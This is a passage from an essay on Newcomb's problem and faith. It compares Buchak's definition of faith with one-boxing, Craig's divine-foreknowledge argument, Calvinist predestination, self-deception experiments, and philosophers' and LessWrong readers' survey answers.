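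She would still tell Dan, so she gains nothing by asking. If asking means missing her chance to speak to him today, she should not ask. Buchak concludes that expected-utility theory sometimes requires faith, most often when a person is already confident, would lose something by waiting, and could find only inconclusive evidence against the claim. She also argues that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably refuse even evidence that takes no time or effort to get, because it might mislead them into giving up an act that would have turned out well. Standard expected-utility theory does not allow them to refuse it for that reason.

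### Two people who take one box

To apply the definition to Newcomb's problem, let X be the claim that the predictor has foreseen your choice correctly.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing is better than two-boxing if the prediction is right and worse if it is wrong, so choosing it means taking a risk on the prediction being right. A causal theorist would object to this comparison because, once the predictor has acted, your choice determines whether the prediction is right. Whether one-boxing is also an act of faith depends on whether the one-boxer would want more evidence before choosing.

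Ruth and Tess are hypothetical one-boxers. Ruth trusts the predictor, has no view about how the predictions work, and has committed to taking one box whatever she learns. Tess follows TDT and takes one box because her diagram has an arrow from the output of her reasoning to the prediction. They act alike in the standard problem but differently when the details change.

Suppose the predictor's accuracy falls to 50%. Tess now values one box at $500,000 and both boxes at $501,000, so she takes both. Ruth keeps her commitment and gives up $1,000 for nothing.

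Now suppose the predictor only tests for a gene that inclines people to take one box, and fills the box for carriers. Its record could be as good as before. Tess takes both boxes because her reasoning doesn't affect her genes. Ruth relies only on the record, so she takes one box. If she always copied the people who do well, she would also give up the chewing gum.

Finally, the record might be false. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right on all 100 observed occasions. One LessWrong commenter would take both boxes, finding it hard to trust such a predictor's ability to predict more than its ability to fake the evidence. Suppose the contents of the box have nothing to do with Tess's choice unless the record is genuine and the predictor follows her reasoning with 99% accuracy. As with a predictor that may track only a trait, one-boxing is better whenever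 she gives this a probability above about one in a thousand. So Tess takes one box even if she strongly suspects a trick.

Tess may not even want to investigate. Suppose h is 75% and someone offers her a report on the predictor's honesty that is right nine times in ten. An unfavorable report would lower h to 25%, still far above one in a thousand. She would take one box whatever the result, so she would not pay a dollar for the report. If it does cost a dollar, she meets Buchak's definition of faith even though she can give a complete argument for her choice, so faith in this sense is compatible with having reasons.

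A smaller prize would give Tess more reason to ask for the report. Another commenter asked what people would do if the opaque box held at most $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times in 1,000. One-boxing is better by $497 if the record is genuine and worse by $1,000 if it is not, so Tess takes one box only if h is above about 67%. At 75% she would take one box, but a bad report would change her mind. The report is therefore worth about $188 to her, and she should ask for it if it is free. Ruth commits without it and loses that $188 on average.

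Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, defends keeping such commitments despite later evidence against them, because steadfastness lets people finish long and risky projects they would otherwise abandon. That is a good reason to stay in a difficult marriage or research programme for a while after a discouraging month, but Ruth is making a single choice between boxes and has no project to finish.

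FDT agents leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million in the other box, and in Bomb they take the left box even when they can see the bomb in it. This can make them seem more steadfast still, but it isn't faith on Buchak's account, which applies only where the evidence is inconclusive. An agent who has looked into the box keeps to her policy knowing exactly what she will lose by it.

### Is "rational agents should win" an article of faith?

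Goetz, who posed Augustine's Paradox, made a similar charge against Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win, calling it "faith in rationality," which Goetz considered an oxymoron.

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky is less attached to any one method than the charge suggests. He uses "rationality" as a label for his beliefs about what wins, where winning means getting whatever you value, including other people's happiness. The label currently covers Bayesian probability theory, but he writes that the theory would have to go "out the window" if people who used it systematically earned less than they would with some alternative, solely because of the decisions it led them to make. He would also take one box without first explaining how his choice could have any bearing on a box that is already full or empty.

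He gives two further reasons for distrusting an idea of rationality that leads to taking both boxes. First, he asks whether you would spend another hour thinking if you were sure it would produce a convincing argument for taking one box. If you would, you are looking for permission to make a choice you already want to make, whereas people normally reason to find out which choice is best. Second, he asks you to imagine that your daughter is dying, that the visible box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and that the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. If these stakes would make you take only the opaque box, he thinks you should revise your idea of what is reasonable.

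A consistent two-boxer can resist both examples. She has no use for the hour, because she thinks nothing she concludes now can fill the box. If her daughter's life depended on the boxes, she would want both serums. The second example may change how people feel about two-boxing, but it has the same structure as the original problem.

Whether the slogan expresses faith depends on what it claims. If "rational" means "whatever wins", the slogan cannot be false, so accepting it carries no risk. If the slogan means that Bayesian methods win, Yudkowsky has said what would make him give them up, and he invites the comparison. His attitude is closer to Erin's than to Ann's. If the slogan means that some way of deciding wins in every possible world, Augustine's Paradox and Skalse's boxes are counterexamples, and continuing to believe it would be misplaced faith.

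Yudkowsky avoids the last claim by counting only losses that come from an agent's decisions. But he also recommends starting with the agents who end up with the most money and inferring from them what is reasonable. In the chewing-gum case, the people who end up best off are mostly those who abstain, and you need a model of which results depend on decisions to see that abstaining isn't why they are better off. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out a theory but had not published it because he wrote too slowly. Readers who took one box based on that post alone had to rely on the predictor's record or on Yudkowsky's word.

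### God as the predictor

With an ordinary predictor, a one-boxer risks finding the box empty. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, considers a predictor who leaves no such risk. William Lane Craig is a Christian philosopher who wants to show that God can know the future without taking away human freedom. He argues that if God fills the boxes, you should take only the opaque one. His main argument, which he credits to Alvin Plantinga, is short:

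1. If you took both boxes, God would have believed that you would take both.
2. If you took both and God had believed this, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.
3. So if you took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty.

A parallel argument shows that if you took one box, it would be full.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that such reasoning needs causes that run backwards in time. Craig replies that the link in step 1 is not causal. He argues that when you choose one box, you make it true that you choose one box, and so also true earlier that you were going to. God knows this because he knows every truth, including truths about the future. Your choice doesn't cause anything in the past, just as a fact doesn't causally affect the sentences that describe it.

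Step 1 also conflicts with Lewis's usual rule for judging what would have happened. Lewis keeps the past as it actually was and changes only the present act. By this rule, someone who will take both boxes would be $1,000 poorer if she took one. Terence Horgan argued that in Newcomb's problem we should instead keep the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the past vary, because we are almost certain the predictor was right. Horgan later called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate", but Craig thinks he conceded too much.

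Craig has a stronger reply when the predictor is God. He distinguishes a being who never makes mistakes from one who cannot make them. If God cannot be mistaken, there is no possible world in which God believed you would take one box and you take both. Even under Lewis's rule, God's past belief must then vary with your choice.

Craig accepts a strange consequence for the case in which both boxes are open and you can see the million. He writes that someone who had resolved to take one box might be tempted to take both but would not, because she would know that if she did, the million would turn out to be a hallucination or otherwise unreal. So she leaves the $1,000, as an FDT agent does.

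Craig also claims that even committed two-boxers must take one box when the predictor is God. Nozick agreed that you should take one box if the predictor sees the future. But Lewis, as Craig mentions in his notes, held that taking both is right even if the predictor is infallible, because the choice has no causal influence on the money. Craig himself replied to Mackie that the link between the choice and God's belief is not causal. Someone who thinks only causal links should guide a choice can therefore accept Craig's account of foreknowledge and still take both boxes. EDT and TDT both recommend taking one.

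Craig argues that if God knows you will take one box, it follows that you *will* not take both, but not that you *cannot*. The opposing argument starts from the premise that you now have no control over what God believed in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, philosophers generally agree that this argument or something close to it is valid, so anyone who wants to keep both foreknowledge and freedom has to reject one of its premises. Craig rejects the premise that God's past beliefs are fixed whatever you do. His position resembles what *Omniscience and free will* calls dependence theory, which says that a past fact need not be fixed if it depends on what you are going to do.

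### Good works and predestination

Foreknowledge differs from predestination, and the difference changes what the theories recommend. *Predestination, Divine Foreknowledge, and Free Will* quotes the philosopher William Rowe, whose first theological worry came from a line in the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century Calvinist statement of belief. According to that line, God has freely and unchangeably ordained everything that happens. Calvinists hold that God chose whom to save, the *elect*, without regard to any good conduct he foresaw in them. They believe God's grace then leads the elect to live well, so good works are a sign of election but not a reason for it.

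This has the same structure as the chewing-gum case, with election in place of the gene and good works in place of giving up gum. Suppose that half of all people are elect, and that 90% of the elect and 20% of everyone else live devoutly. As in Augustine's Paradox, let heaven be worth 100, a selfish life 10, and missing heaven 0.

| | Devout life | Selfish life |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of election, given that life | 82% | 11% |
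| Value on a simple evidential calculation | 82 | 21 |
| Value on CDT and TDT | 50 | 60 |

The simple evidential calculation favors devotion because choosing it would be excellent news about whether the agent is elected. CDT and TDT recommend selfishness because her chance of election is 50% whatever she does. A Calvinist can still do good out of gratitude to God or concern for other people, motives that this calculation leaves out.

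Suppose instead that God elects the people he foresees will live well. God's foreknowledge then depends on the output of the agent's reasoning, and her election depends on that foreknowledge, so good works resemble one-boxing. With perfect foresight, TDT and EDT value a devout life at 100 and a selfish one at 10. CDT still recommends selfishness, because God chose whom to elect long ago.

Actual alternatives to Calvinism fit Newcomb's problem less neatly. Followers of the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius hold that God elects those whose *faith* he foresees. On this view, good works resemble one-boxing only to the extent that they are part of that faith, and someone who tries to acquire faith for the reward faces the same problems as Pascal's convert.

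The Calvinist diagram is also less clear if God ordains how people think. A gene's effect on how people reason doesn't depend on where that reasoning leads, but God would know where each way of reasoning leads before giving it to anyone. Suppose Tess's way of reasoning led to selfishness. God would probably not have given it to the elect, so a person who reasons as she does would probably not be saved. If Tess holds fixed how she reasons, her conclusion bears on her election, and she should live devoutly. If she instead holds fixed which person she is, God would have given her a different way of reasoning, and her conclusion makes no difference to her election. TDT has no settled rule for which to hold fixed.

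### Acting to get good news

People do sometimes act to produce a favourable sign. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The students thought they were taking part in a study of the psychological and medical aspects of athletics (PsyBlog, *Self-Deception In Psychology*, 2023). Between the two trials, the experimenters told some of them that people with healthy hearts can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and told the others that people with healthy hearts can bear it for less time.

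The students' times tended to change in the direction they had heard was healthy. Keeping an arm in cold water for a few more seconds does not improve anyone's heart, so they were acting like someone who gives up gum to avoid having the gene. Afterwards, only nine of the 38 admitted trying to change their times. Those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

The denials matter because a student who noticed that she was holding on for the sake of the result would learn nothing about her heart from it. The tickle defence relies on the same reasoning, so even EDT, carefully applied, would not recommend the extra pain. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested the idea that people can fool themselves in this way only when a task is too imprecise for them to tell whether they are observing their own behaviour or deliberately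 changing it.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what happens in such a person's mind. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, contrast the view that self-deception is only wishful judgement with the view that one part of the self manipulates what another part learns. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, lists the cold-water experiment among the influential studies that treat self-deception like deceiving another person. He opposes that approach. The experiment has only 38 participants and cannot settle the disagreement.

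It does suggest a practical way to tell one-boxing from acting for good news. Tess can say openly that she is taking one box to get the million, and a predictor who has followed her reasoning will still have filled the box. But if a student says openly that she is keeping her arm in the water to get a healthy result, the result is no longer good evidence that she is healthy.

In Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, students read about an election. They were more likely to say they would vote if they believed the outcome depended on turnout among people who shared their politics than if they believed it depended on unaligned voters. Quattrone and Tversky call this the *voter's illusion*, because a single vote has the same effect in both cases. A TDT agent would not always agree that it is an illusion. The output of her reasoning affects how many of her party's other supporters turn out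 if they decide whether to vote by the same reasoning, but not if they merely share her politics.

### What philosophers and LessWrong readers choose

Surveys give a little support to the idea that one-boxing is related to religion. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, polled 931 faculty members in 2009 and found that two-boxers were slightly more likely to be atheists. The table shows the share of each group that accepted or leaned towards each answer.

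| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 (217) | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 (931) | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 (31) | 25.8% | 61.3% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 (1,183) | 61.4% | 6.6% |
| Philosophers, 2020 (1,071) | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 (48) | 21% | 73% |

The 2009 and 2020 figures for philosophers are closer than they look. The later survey covered a wider range of departments, and its percentages leave out the 714 of 1,785 respondents who, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. When the surveyors looked at departments like those in the first survey and counted everyone, they found 20.1% for one box and 31.2% for two, almost the same as in 2009. The 2020 figures for decision theorists come from a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey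 Results*, whose author thinks the specialists are "astonishingly wrong".

Among the 655 people who answered both questions in 2009, the correlation between two-boxing and atheism was 0.125. A correlation of 0 means the answers were unrelated, and 1 means they always went together. Squaring 0.125 gives about 0.016, so philosophers' views on God account for less than 2% of the variation in their answers about the boxes. For comparison, PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* gives 0.393 for atheism and physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, which is about 15% of the variation.

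A weak correlation can still reflect a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose everyone gave a simple answer to both questions, five in six were atheists, and 60% took two boxes. A coefficient of 0.125 would then mean that about 63% of atheists and 46% of theists took two boxes. This fits the LessWrong post's report that most theists with an opinion take one box, but a large minority of each group would still make the opposite choice from the majority.

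The difference is probably not due to chance alone. PhilPapers' *Correlations* warns that significance tests are hard to interpret when there are so many correlations to choose from. The survey's 30 questions form 435 pairs, and the reported probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance is one in a thousand. If no questions were related, we would expect fewer than one such result among all the pairs.

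But the correlation doesn't show that belief in God leads people to take one box. Decision theorists are more likely than other philosophers to be atheists and much more likely to take both boxes, so training in the subject may explain part of the correlation. Theists may also find it easier to imagine a predictor who is never wrong, in which case they are answering a slightly different question. And anyone who does take one box for religious reasons may be persuaded by an argument like Craig's rather than acting out of unreasoning trust.

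LessWrong readers are a clear counterexample to any simple link between one-boxing and religion. Atheism is popular among them, yet those with a firm answer favoured one box by about nine to one. In a separate poll on the forum, a majority reported being at least 99% confident in one-boxing. Commenters suggested that Yudkowsky's arguments had persuaded readers, that readers think more about programs that can simulate people, or that members of any close group tend to come to agree. According to the post, nearly everything on the forum about decision theory had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Some of those readers may reason like Tess, and others may trust Yudkowsky much as Ruth trusts the predictor. The surveys can't distinguish the two groups because they recorded only which boxes people would take, not what evidence would change their minds.
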